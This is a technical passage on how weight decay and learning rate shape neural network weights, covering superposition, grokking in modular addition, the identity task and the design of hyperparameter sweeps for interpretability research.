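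If only the first feature is present, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its components along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. If the first two features are present together, the activation vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the values after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

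SVD can't recover the three features here. The matrix whose rows are the feature directions has two equal singular values of 1.22, so SVD could return any two perpendicular directions in the plane. Someone who expected each pattern to have one meaning would look for two meanings and miss that there are three.

Nor can a better arrangement avoid the overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a lower limit for n directions of length one in m dimensions, where the largest overlap is at least

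√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For three directions in two dimensions, this limit is 0.5, which is the overlap in the example. With a third dimension, the overlap could be zero. A penalty that reduces the matrix from rank three to rank two therefore forces it to either overlap the features or drop one. The overlaps can be much smaller in large models, since the lower limit for 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions is only 0.03.

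#### The effect of weight decay

Liu, Liu and Gore varied weight decay in a toy model that compresses 1,000 features, some much more common than others, into 10 to 100 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Stronger decay gave weaker superposition. With strong decay, the model stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the common ones, and gave the others vectors close to zero. With little decay, or with "negative decay", which pushes every feature's vector towards length one, it stored nearly all the features in overlapping directions.

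Representing a rare feature lowers the average loss only slightly, so a moderate penalty is usually enough to remove it. The weights become easier to read partly because the model represents fewer features. In the toy model, stronger superposition gave a lower loss at the same number of dimensions.

Liu, Liu and Gore also examined four families of published language models and found strong superposition in all of them. They didn't retrain these models with different weight decay settings, so the toy-model result doesn't show how much decay would be needed to reduce superposition in a language model, or how that would affect the loss.

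### Shorter descriptions and readable ones

A penalty that leaves a network with fewer weights or patterns reduces how much there is to explain, but it doesn't guarantee that what remains is meaningful. A random matrix with all but 1,000 entries deleted has a short description, as does a product of two thin random matrices, and neither means anything. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether the remaining weights or patterns have a meaning.

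The studies of sparse transformers come closest to doing this. Gao and colleagues had people read three circuits and check their readings by changing activations and constructing inputs that should cause errors. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated both the reading and the intervention for single weights. Liu, Gan and Tegmark removed modules and edited individual weights in small networks. The two penalties on singular values have no comparable test so far, only Li's picture of the query-key product.

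The same rule-testing procedure could fill this gap. A researcher would remove one pattern σuvᵀ instead of a single weight, propose a rule for where the predictions change, and test that rule on new text. If the rules held for more patterns after spectral decay than after ordinary decay, in models with the same loss, the penalty would have made the matrices easier to read as well as smaller.

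## Tasks whose weights can be checked against a known solution

A matrix with a low stable rank is organised, but it may not contain the right rule. For some small tasks, we can work out by hand which weights would solve the problem and compare a trained matrix with them. Two such tasks have been especially useful for studying optimiser settings: copying the input, and adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

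### Copying the input

*Learning the identity* studies a network with two layers and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The network computes

(I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

where I is the identity matrix. The correct output is x, but the training labels contain random noise. Write A for I + W₁ and B for I + W₂. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task, but so does any invertible A if B is its inverse. With a single input number, A = 2 and B = 0.5 are as correct as A = 1 and B = 1.

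The amount of gradient noise differs between these solutions. In one dimension, the average squared gradient from a single example is 4(A² + 1/A²), which is 17 at A = 2 and 8 at A = 1. Noisy steps of finite size make the weights drift along the set of correct solutions towards smaller gradients, so they end near A = 1 or A = −1. In more dimensions, if the label noise is equally strong in every direction, the gradients are smallest when A is any rotation or reflection.

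The eigenvalues of A show which solution the network has learned. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it preserves, and complex eigenvalues describe rotations. The eigenvalues of a rotation or reflection lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, while those of the identity are all +1. The researchers trained 16 networks with 16×16 matrices for two million steps. The eigenvalues spread along an arc near the unit circle without weight decay, but gathered near +1 with weight decay of λ = 0.02 in the convention used here.

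Decay has this effect because it acts on W₁, the difference between A and the identity. If A rotates a plane by an angle θ, the squared entries of W₁ sum to 4 − 4cos θ, which is 4 for a quarter turn and 0 for no rotation. Neither the loss nor the gradient noise depends on the angle, so nothing opposes decay, and even weak decay eventually removes the rotation.

Some networks with large starting weights ended with one eigenvalue at −1 and the rest at +1. Their A had a negative determinant, so it could not reach the identity without passing through a matrix with no inverse, and B grows without limit near such a matrix. The closest these networks can get to the identity is a reflection along a single direction.

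Weight decay thus favours the solution with the smallest weights, and whether that is also the simplest function depends on how the network is built. Without skip connections, decay would act on A and B themselves. The squared entries of every 16×16 rotation, including the identity, sum to 16, so decay would not favour the identity over any other rotation.

Stable rank would not reflect this improvement, because rotations and the identity both have singular values of one. A therefore has a stable rank of 16 with or without decay, although only the identity is easy to read.

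Weight decay has less effect when label noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Without decay, a direction with four times the average noise variance has a singular value of 1.41 in A. If the decay penalty has the same coefficient as the noise term, the value falls to 1.31, and no finite coefficient brings it down to 1.

The weights can also go to zero without weight decay. When the researchers wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, each factor's gradient contained the other factor, so the gradient noise vanished when both factors were zero. The layers' own contribution fell to about 0.2 per cent of the input's size, compared with 91 per cent for single matrices. All these experiments used plain SGD with a constant learning rate and new examples at every step.

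### Adding with waves

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number p. One way to compute it is to place the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which says how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Each coordinate of the point is a wave in a. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles α and β:

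cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, the angles for 5 and 4 are 257° and 206°, their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The angle-addition formulas give the point (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of the number 2. The network can score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and this point.

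| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

In addition modulo p = 7, using a second frequency raises the correct answer's lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. For p = 113, any single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.998, so a network needs several frequencies to give the correct answer a high probability.

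Nanda and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They rewrote the embedding weights as sums of waves, and a few frequencies accounted for nearly all of the weights. Most neurons in the feed-forward layer responded to only one of these frequencies. The matrix that turned the neurons' outputs into scores had about ten strong patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Removing one of the five frequencies from the network made its answers worse, but removing everything else did not.

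The known solution predicts both how many patterns the weights should contain and what they should look like. Five frequencies could produce a stable rank near ten, but so could ten meaningless patterns, and only comparing the patterns with waves can distinguish the two cases.

#### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also add with waves in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the clock and the alternative the pizza. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the pizza's steps. The network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average points in the direction halfway between the two angles, or exactly opposite. The feed-forward layer then doubles the angle, which turns half the sum into the whole sum and removes the ambiguity. The score for an answer c is

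|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor depends on the difference between the inputs, because two points on opposite sides of a circle average to its centre, which gives no direction. At frequency 1 and p = 7, the first factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 5 + 1. A researcher can therefore tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether the scores are weaker for certain input differences.

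Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the clock and pizza algorithms as they changed the network's width and the strength of its attention. Both are architectural choices, so the experiment doesn't show that learning rate or weight decay can switch the algorithm. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel or used solutions with no circle at all. A comparison of optimiser settings therefore needs a fixed architecture and a check of which algorithm each run learned.

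The two algorithms' weights differ in detail, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, both algorithms are versions of one procedure. In this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the output combines these sets.

### Learning rate, decay and the onset of grokking

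Networks trained on modular addition often fit their training examples long before they can answer new ones, a delay called grokking. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, mapped when this happens. Their networks had a trainable embedding for each symbol and a decoder that turned embeddings into an answer. They varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and recorded when accuracy reached 90 per cent.

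| Outcome | Fits the training examples | Answers new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, with little delay |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes, much later |
| Memorisation | Yes | No |
| Confusion | No | No |

A fast decoder with little weight decay memorised, because it could fit the answers before the embeddings became organised. A fast decoder with strong weight decay ended in confusion. In all the tasks shown, grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, and the researchers suggest that it is a sign of badly tuned settings. A later sweep of learning rates in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) is consistent with this. Networks with rates of 0.003 or more learned the rule within 1,000 steps, so memorising and generalising overlapped.

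*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varies only weight decay, with ten seeds for each of eight settings, on an arithmetic task modulo 97 at a learning rate of η = 0.001. The last column is calculated from the reported steps.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Average steps | λ·Ση at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 each | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 1.5 |
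| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | 87 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

As λ rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the number of steps needed fell sixfold, while the accumulated decay λ·Ση changed by a factor of only 1.7. By this measure, λ = 0.01 would need well over 100,000 steps, and a shorter run would look like permanent memorisation.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar result from a map of outcomes across learning rates and decay settings. When the decay was halved, crossing from memorisation to grokking required about 2.2 times the learning rate. It would have required twice the rate if only the product of learning rate and decay mattered.

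#### Why generalisation can wait for decay

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every training example has x₁ = x₂. The true rule is x₁ + x₂, but any weights that sum to 2 fit the training data. Weights of 3 and −1 fit, for example, but give 3 instead of 1 for the new input (1, 0). The gradient of the loss is the same for both weights, so only weight decay shrinks the difference between them. Starting from 3 and −1, the weights reach about 1.45 and 0.55 when λ·Ση (the decay coefficient times the sum of the learning rates) is 1.5, and about 1.04 and 0.96 when it is 4, ignoring a slight shrinkage of their sum. Meanwhile, the model's predictions on the training examples hardly change.

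*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) solves a more general version of this model exactly. It reports that the delay in modular addition follows the predicted scaling.

In this example, decay would fail if the true rule were 2x₁, because it would still lead to the same equal weights. Decay helps when the rule needs smaller weights than the other solutions that fit the training data.

### Grokking without weight decay

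Weight decay appears essential in several studies. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), all 24 networks trained with decay grokked, compared with 1 of 24 trained without it. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), decay was the main influence on whether and when networks grokked. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that wave patterns form in two-layer networks only once decay passes a threshold.

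*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reason for these failures. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs. Eventually the correct answer's score is so far ahead that rounding removes the others from the calculation. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves 1, so an alternative disappears when its score is about 17 lower. If all the alternatives disappear, the example's loss is exactly zero and it contributes no gradient. The network then stops learning, even if it would otherwise have learned the rule.

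Weight decay counteracts this growth. Prieto and colleagues instead removed the part of the gradient that points along the weights, and their networks generalised without decay and without the usual delay. They conclude that decay's main roles in these tasks are to prevent rounding errors and to stop the weights from merely scaling up. Lee computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic when training with AdamW to avoid the same rounding errors.

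Other penalties can also replace weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a network grokked modular addition under an L1 penalty and under a penalty on the sum of singular values. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm of the weights rose while the network generalised. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* proposes that generalisation begins when the norm falls below a fixed threshold. The L1 result counts against this, at least for penalties other than weight decay.

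Researchers disagree about how widely grokking occurs without regularisation. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) accepts that it occurs in classification, where it tends to be later and less sharp, but reports no known case in regression. Prieto and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 study that found grokking with a squared-error loss and no regularisation. In the theoretical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the delay before generalisation can persist without weight decay, and regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given test target.

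Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking, but it reliably triggers it at ordinary settings because it limits the growth of the outputs and moves weights that the training data leave undetermined. A network that never grokked without decay may have lacked either of these effects. Rerunning it with the loss computed in 64-bit precision is an easy way to rule out rounding error as the cause.

### Fifteen networks that resisted truncation

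In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (dated 2025, though it cites work from 2026) asked whether networks that have grokked can be compressed. Each network learned x + y, x·y and x² + y² modulo 97 at the same time, with a shared embedding and transformer layers but a separate output matrix for each operation. Xu trained 15 networks, combining three model sizes, from 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, with five weight decay settings from 0.1 to 1.0. All were trained on half of the 9,409 number pairs using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and every training example at each step, and all of them grokked. In the smallest model, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the time to grok from about 157,000 steps to 25,000.

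Xu then subtracted the starting weights from the final ones and applied SVD to the difference. On average, capturing 90 per cent of its squared weight took 44 to 52 per cent of the possible patterns, and capturing 99 per cent took 77 to 80 per cent. To test whether the weaker patterns mattered, Xu added only the strongest patterns of each difference back to the starting weights and ran the network. With 50 patterns per matrix, which Xu says preserved about 88 per cent of the squared weight, accuracy was at chance. It began to recover at 80 to 100 patterns. The next table shows the accuracy with 64 patterns per matrix.

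| Model | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 67% | 22% | 3.5% |
| Medium | 87% | 38% | 3.3% |
| Largest | 74% | 70% | 8.2% |

The paper's introduction gives an average of about 1 per cent for this test, but its results contradict that figure. However, stronger decay clearly made the networks harder to compress, which is surprising.

Xu obtained a much shorter description from the whole training run by flattening all the weights of each checkpoint into one vector and finding the main directions in which this vector had moved. Five directions were enough to restore 93 to 99 per cent accuracy. The operations were also separable. Removing ten directions to which addition was especially sensitive lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 points and left the other operations within 1 per cent of their original accuracy.

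Xu concludes that a learned algorithm is spread across all the patterns of all the matrices, but the truncation method allows a simpler explanation.

#### What the difference contains

With a learning rate of η = 0.001, the decay exponent λ·Ση had reached about 16 at λ = 0.1 and 25 at λ = 1.0 by the time the smallest model grokked. Weight decay had therefore erased the starting weights, so subtracting them from the trained weights added noise instead of removing it.

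Suppose a 128×128 matrix starts with random entries of standard deviation 0.088, so its squared weights sum to about 128. After training, it contains only six patterns of strength 2, so its squared weights sum to 24 and its stable rank is 6. The difference between the trained and starting matrices has a squared sum of about 152 and a stable rank of about 24. The 64 strongest patterns in this difference account for about 91 per cent of its squared sum, but adding only those patterns to the starting matrix does not cancel the weaker half of the random start. The leftover noise has a squared sum of about 14, more than half the trained matrix's 24.

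This would also explain why stronger decay made truncation more harmful. If decay halves the strength of the learned patterns, their squared weight falls to 6 while the leftover noise stays at about 14. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the size measure recorded after grokking fell from 1,942 at λ = 0.1 to 266 at λ = 1.0.

Xu's spectra fit this account. In a random square matrix, the largest 51 per cent of the patterns hold 90 per cent of the squared weight, and the largest 77 per cent hold 99 per cent, close to the measured values. The shape of the spectrum also hardly changed with weight decay, as one would expect if the erased starting weights dominated it. The directions of the whole run don't have this problem, because they include the erasure of the starting weights in every matrix at once.

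This does not prove that the finished matrices have low rank. Testing that would require truncating the final weights themselves, without subtracting anything. Until someone does so, the experiment is weak evidence that grokked solutions need nearly every pattern.

#### Comparison with networks of low stable rank

Lee's AdamW networks seem to show the opposite, because the mean stable rank of their later layers fell from 256 (113 for the last layer) to about 6 or 7. But Lee measured the finished matrices, not their change from the start. In the example above, the same matrix has a stable rank of 6 by Lee's method and 24 by Xu's, so the choice of measure could account for much of the disagreement.

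Another study by Xu, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), supports this reading. It examined the query matrix itself in transformers that learned to process nested brackets. The matrix's three largest singular values started almost equal, at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000 in one run with decay, the largest value was 1.24 and the second largest was below 0.001, while runs without decay kept their values close together. The gap was still small when the networks grokked and widened long afterwards, so learning this rule did not require low rank.

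The number of patterns a network needs may also depend on the task. A bracket task could need fewer than an arithmetic task, and a network that learns three operations could need more than a network that only adds.

The role of architecture is harder to judge. Lee's networks have neither skip connections nor normalisation, whereas Xu's transformers have both. Li's transformer with normalised queries and keys had a stable rank of about 25 under ordinary decay, not far below the 32 of a random matrix of that size, but the decay was also much weaker than Lee's. A fair comparison would train both architectures on addition alone, with the same λ·Ση, and apply the same measure to the final weights.

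Lee's low stable ranks don't show that the layers contain the wave algorithm either, because Lee didn't compare the patterns with waves or remove them. One sign that the layers might contain it is that the two strongest patterns in each of these layers differed in strength by only 3 to 4 per cent on average. The cosine and sine of one frequency would form such a pair.

A network's layers can become closely aligned without the network learning the rule. Of the 512 AdamW networks, 14 fitted all their training examples but never answered more than 3 per cent of new ones correctly. In these 14, the strongest output pattern of each layer still matched the strongest input pattern of the next almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, slightly higher than in the networks that generalised.

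### From small tasks to language models

These checks are hard to repeat in a language model, mainly because nobody knows the right weights in advance. Nanda and colleagues could rewrite their matrices as waves because modular addition has a circular structure. For most of what a language model does, researchers have no such hint about which patterns to look for.

The training conditions also differ. Networks that grok train on the same few thousand examples many times, while language models train on much of their text once or a few times, so the gap between memorising and generalising is smaller for them. Accumulated decay is also much larger in the small tasks, reaching 16 to 25 in Xu's smallest model, compared with 0.31 in the short OLMo-2 runs at the usual λ = 0.1. A result obtained at λ = 1 over tens of thousands of steps is therefore weak evidence about a language model in which most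 of the starting weights are still present.

Xu also cautions that language models may have a different weight structure, and that solutions to tasks that don't require exact computation may not be spread over many patterns. The short description based on the training run requires saved checkpoints, which developers of published models often don't release.

The arithmetic of the updates carries over more safely to large models, because weight decay shrinks whatever the data leave undetermined in a network of any size. The small tasks also provide counterexamples that apply to large models. A rotation and the identity have the same singular values, and a network that has only memorised can have neatly aligned layers, so neither singular values nor layer alignment can establish on its own that a language model's weights are interpretable.

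## Running a sweep and judging its result

When changing one setting alters a weight matrix, more than one explanation usually fits. For instance, raising the weight decay λ makes old weights fade faster and also shrinks the matrix. A grid of runs can separate these two effects.

The example here is a language model trained with AdamW at every combination of three learning rates η (0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001) and three weight decays (0.03, 0.1 and 0.3). Three random seeds per combination make 27 runs. All runs use the same batch size and warmup, and train for 100,000 steps at the full learning rate before a cooldown to zero.

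### Two diagonals of the grid

Each cell below gives the accumulated decay λ·Ση at the end of the full-rate phase, then the predicted equilibrium norm (the size at which decay and updates balance) relative to the centre cell.

| | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.0001 | 0.3; 1.05 | 1; 0.58 | 3; 0.33 |
| η = 0.0003 | 0.9; 1.83 | 3; 1 | 9; 0.58 |
| η = 0.001 | 3; 3.33 | 10; 1.83 | 30; 1.05 |

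Along the middle row, λ rises tenfold, so old weights fade ten times as fast and the predicted norm falls by a factor of 3.2. Either change could affect the spectrum. Along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, ηλ stays at 0.00003, so decay leaves 5 per cent of the starting weights in all three cells, while the predicted norm changes tenfold. If the stable rank changes along the row but not along this diagonal, the speed of fading is a better explanation than the norm.

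On the other diagonal, the predicted norm stays within about 5 per cent while the accumulated decay rises from 0.3 to 30. The top-left run is too short to reach its equilibrium, which would take well over 100,000 steps. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison with Llama-style models. Raising η and λ by the same factor hardly changed the singular values of the feed-forward matrices. Doubling λ alone divided them all by about 1.4 and left the shape of the spectrum nearly unchanged.

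If that holds generally, differences in stable rank between settings should mostly disappear once runs have settled. But Fan and colleagues judged the shape from plots averaged over layers and did not examine the attention products, where the evidence that decay lowers rank is strongest.

Early in training, the size of the updates relative to the weights differs along the ηλ diagonal. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that a low η with a high λ acts like extra warmup. In their simplified model, with starting entries of typical size 0.02, relative updates at η = 0.0001 are at first 10 per cent as large as those at η = 0.001. They reach 51 per cent after 10,000 steps and 94 per cent after 50,000. The summed learning rate Ση also differs tenfold throughout, so a change along this diagonal was not necessarily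 caused by the norm.

*Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) tests more directly whether the norm causes later differences between runs. It takes one run without decay and one with decay only in the first tenth of training, and gives each hidden matrix in one run the norm of its counterpart in the other. Training then continues without decay, on the original data order and schedule. If the norm causes a later difference, the altered run should resemble the run that supplied its norms in that respect.

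Someone who can't afford 27 runs can train only the two diagonals, which share the centre cell and need 15.

### Equal steps, equal loss or equal effective rate

Comparing runs after the same number of steps is the natural way to choose a setting, because it shows what each one produces with a fixed amount of training. But a run that learns slowly may have a different weight spectrum only because it has learned less by that point.

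Comparing runs at equal loss shows whether networks that predict equally well have different weights. *Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to changes in its weights. It compares two runs only over the losses that both reached, interpolating between checkpoints. In a small network, SGD came within 2 per cent of full-batch gradient descent on this measure at equal loss, while Adam differed by about 15 per cent, consistently across six initialisations.

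The learning-rate schedule can make matching by loss misleading. Because the loss drops when the learning rate falls, a checkpoint from one run's cooldown may match the loss of another run's full-rate checkpoint but contain much less temporary noise. It is safer to match within the full-rate phase, or to run the same cooldown from each matched checkpoint. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu and colleagues also compared runs at equal tokens and at equal fractions of the schedule.

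Comparing models at equal loss also helps to test whether one optimiser is merely slower than another. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) found that GPT-2-style models trained with AdamW for 12,000 steps matched the perplexity of those trained for 6,000 steps with Dion, a relative of Muon that limits the rank of its updates. They then measured how the number of strong activation directions grew with the width of the feed-forward layers. By their fits, doubling the width increased this number by about 41 per cent under Dion, compared with about 22 per cent under AdamW after 6,000 steps and almost nothing after 12,000. Longer training therefore moved AdamW further from Dion, although the AdamW fits were poor.

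The gap was much smaller by effective rank. Doubling the width raised effective rank by about 67 per cent under Dion and 49 per cent under the longer AdamW run. Anyone running a sweep should choose the main measure beforehand, since it is easy to find one afterwards that shows a difference.

Matching the effective learning rate tests only whether a setting does anything beyond changing the size of updates relative to the weights. Settings on the ηλ diagonal, which share the same product ηλ, have approximately the same effective learning rate once the weight norms have settled. An exact match requires adjusting η throughout the run. Settings on the diagonal may also have roughly the same loss, because Fan and colleagues found a range of settings with almost identical final losses in which a higher λ went with a lower η.

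### The minimum record

A sweep needs a record that allows all these comparisons afterwards:

- the initial weights themselves, as well as the seed
- η and λ at every step, and which matrices the decay applies to
- the norm of every matrix at regular intervals
- checkpoints throughout training, including one just before the learning rate falls and one after the cooldown
- the loss on a fixed set of held-out examples
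- every structure measure for the trained matrix and for a random matrix of the same shape and variance
- the result of each seed, not just the average

For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 checkpoints per run take about 160 gigabytes for the whole sweep at 32-bit precision.

Every cell should use the same three seeds, so that each setting is run from the same three sets of starting weights and with the data in the same three orders. *Learning the identity* used shared starting weights for its runs with and without decay. Comparing settings within each seed removes some of the variation that comes from the starting weights.

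### Judging a pattern

It makes sense to ask the cheap questions before the expensive ones:

1. Is the pattern beyond chance?
2. Is it left over from initialisation?
3. Does removing it change the network's behaviour?
4. Does it recur across seeds?
5. Does it hold at another model size?

Suppose a 1,024×1,024 matrix has average stable ranks of 150, 80 and 70 along the middle row as λ rises, and 84, 80 and 77 along the ηλ diagonal. These numbers are invented for illustration.

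All of them are far below 256, the value for a random matrix, so the matrix is organised in every cell. Counting outliers takes more care, because the count depends on the estimated noise edge. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the matrix's longer side divided by its shorter one. According to the paper, the resulting threshold is approximate because trained weights aren't Gaussian.

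The estimate also seems to be wrong for random square matrices, where the noise variance should equal the mean squared singular value in the units of this formula. The median squared singular value is only about 0.65 times the mean, so halving it gives about a third of the correct variance. With the standard formula for the edge, variance × (1 + √γ)², about 31 per cent of a random matrix's singular values would then count as outliers. Running the same code on the initial weights reveals such an error, because it should find almost no outliers there.

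#### Leftover initialisation

At λ = 0.03 in the middle row, decay alone leaves 41 per cent of the starting matrix, against 5 per cent at λ = 0.1. Suppose subtracting the remaining part of W₀ lowers the hypothetical stable rank from 150 to 85. Then most of the apparent effect of stronger decay came from removing random starting weights, and a longer run at λ = 0.03 should show much the same structure as the run at λ = 0.1. If the starting weights are unavailable, one can instead repeat a run with a different initial scale, as Das and colleagues did.

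#### Removal

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) set groups of singular values in language models' weight matrices to zero and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing the largest values raised perplexity the most in every type of matrix. In the feed-forward matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle.

The singular values of a random rectangular matrix have a lower noise edge as well as an upper one. With 4,096 rows, 1,024 columns and entries of standard deviation 0.02, they lie between about 0.64 and 1.92. A singular value of 0.3 is then as clear a departure from randomness as one of 2.3, so removal tests should cover the whole spectrum.

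#### Seeds

With only three seeds per cell, in one out of ten comparisons between two cells, every run in one cell will score higher than every run in the other even if the setting has no effect. Pooling the variation within all nine cells gives a better estimate of the noise, if the noise is similar across cells. If the pooled standard deviation in the invented example is 5, the difference between two cell averages has a standard error of about 4.1. The difference of 7 along the diagonal is less than two standard errors, while the difference of 70 along the row is far too large to be chance.

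An average can also hide the fact that runs reached two kinds of solution, such as the identity and the reflections in *Learning the identity*. With only three seeds, it is better to plot every run.

### Repeating the result at another size

The same η and λ have different effects in a wider model. Under a common set of scaling rules, the maximal update parameterisation (μP), AdamW's learning rate for hidden matrices is inversely proportional to width. Researchers disagree about how to scale λ. The table starts from the centre cell and shows options for a model four times as wide, for which μP lowers η from 0.0003 to 0.000075. The last column uses a fit by Fan and colleagues, in which the largest singular value is proportional to √(η/λ) times the width to the power 0.75.

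| Rule for λ | New λ | New ηλ | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it fixed | 0.1 | 0.0000075 | 1.41 times as large |
| Scale with √width | 0.2 | 0.000015 | Unchanged |
| Scale with width | 0.4 | 0.00003 | 0.71 times as large |

Fan and colleagues recommend the square-root rule, under which the best η and λ both carried over between models from about 19 million to 500 million parameters. Kosson and colleagues found that scaling λ with width worked much better than keeping it fixed, because each update then changed a layer's output by a similar proportion at every width. *GQA-μP* (2026) also argues that λ should scale with width, because decay otherwise becomes negligible in wide models.

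In a study of weights, the quantity to hold fixed across runs depends on the explanation being tested. It should be ηλ if a pattern seems to come from how quickly weight decay shrinks the weights, and the largest singular value if the pattern seems to depend on the size of the weights.

Training wider models for longer complicates this further. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model four times as wide needs about 16 times as many steps at the same batch size, so keeping ηλ fixed raises λ·Ση from 3 to 48. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, conclude that a constant ηλ is inadequate in this setting. Scaling ηλ as 1/width² reduced the shift in the best learning rate, but the loss curves around the optimum still changed shape, and they leave open which rule is right.

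They also traced most of μP's advantage over standard scaling to the learning rate of the embeddings, which should not fall with width. When it did fall, training became unstable near the best learning rate. If a pattern disappears in a wider model, the cause may therefore be embeddings that trained too slowly, rather than width itself. They ran only one seed per configuration, so small differences between configurations may be due to chance.

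A sweep should vary width and depth separately at first. In tests with a Muon variant, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found that the best learning rate carried over between depths under standard scaling with layer normalisation, but not when width and depth grew together. In *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, Zhao (2026) warns that a model trained with Muon can meet μP's conditions on the largest singular values at the start of training but violate them later.

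Structure measures need their own adjustment for model size. If the fit by Fan and colleagues holds, making a model four times as wide doubles the stable rank of its matrices, while the random baseline quadruples. The matrices then look less organised by raw stable rank but more organised relative to the baseline. Liu and colleagues likewise had to move the band of activation directions they measured, from ranks 100–200 in 12-layer models to 400–800 in 48-layer ones. They chose from a list of bands fixed in advance, which limits the scope for picking a band because it gives the expected result.

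A reasonable standard is that the ordering of settings should hold at a different model size, even if the exact values change. When Jha and Reagen moved from base models of 160 million parameters to 350 million, Muon still converted extra width into strong activation directions better than AdamW. The exponents for all tokens together rose from 0.82 to 1.21 for Muon and from 0.29 to 0.46 for AdamW.

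### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Near-random matrix, good accuracy | Leftover start; learned patterns below the noise edge; a layer the network barely uses | Correlate the matrix with its starting weights, then reset this layer to them. A loss of accuracy means that it had learned something |
| One dominant pattern | A constant offset shared by all inputs; an early checkpoint; too much decay; a real rule | Replace the pattern's output with its average. If behaviour stays the same, it supplied only a constant. Otherwise, compare later checkpoints and a run with less decay |
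| Collapsing norms | A falling learning rate with fixed λ; too much decay | Repeat the cooldown with λ lowered in proportion to η. If the norms now hold steady, the schedule was responsible |
| Outlier columns | A small normalisation gain offset by large weights; Adam's separate treatment of each coordinate | Multiply each column by its gain. If outliers remain, train the same model with Muon and compare |
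| Different spectra at equal loss | Seed variation; different points in the schedule; different solutions | Compare with the spread across seeds, then match the schedule and train the slower run for longer |

A gain and its column affect the network only through their product, so every spectrum in the sweep should include the gains. Otherwise two runs may appear to differ when the only change is in how that product is split between gains and weights.
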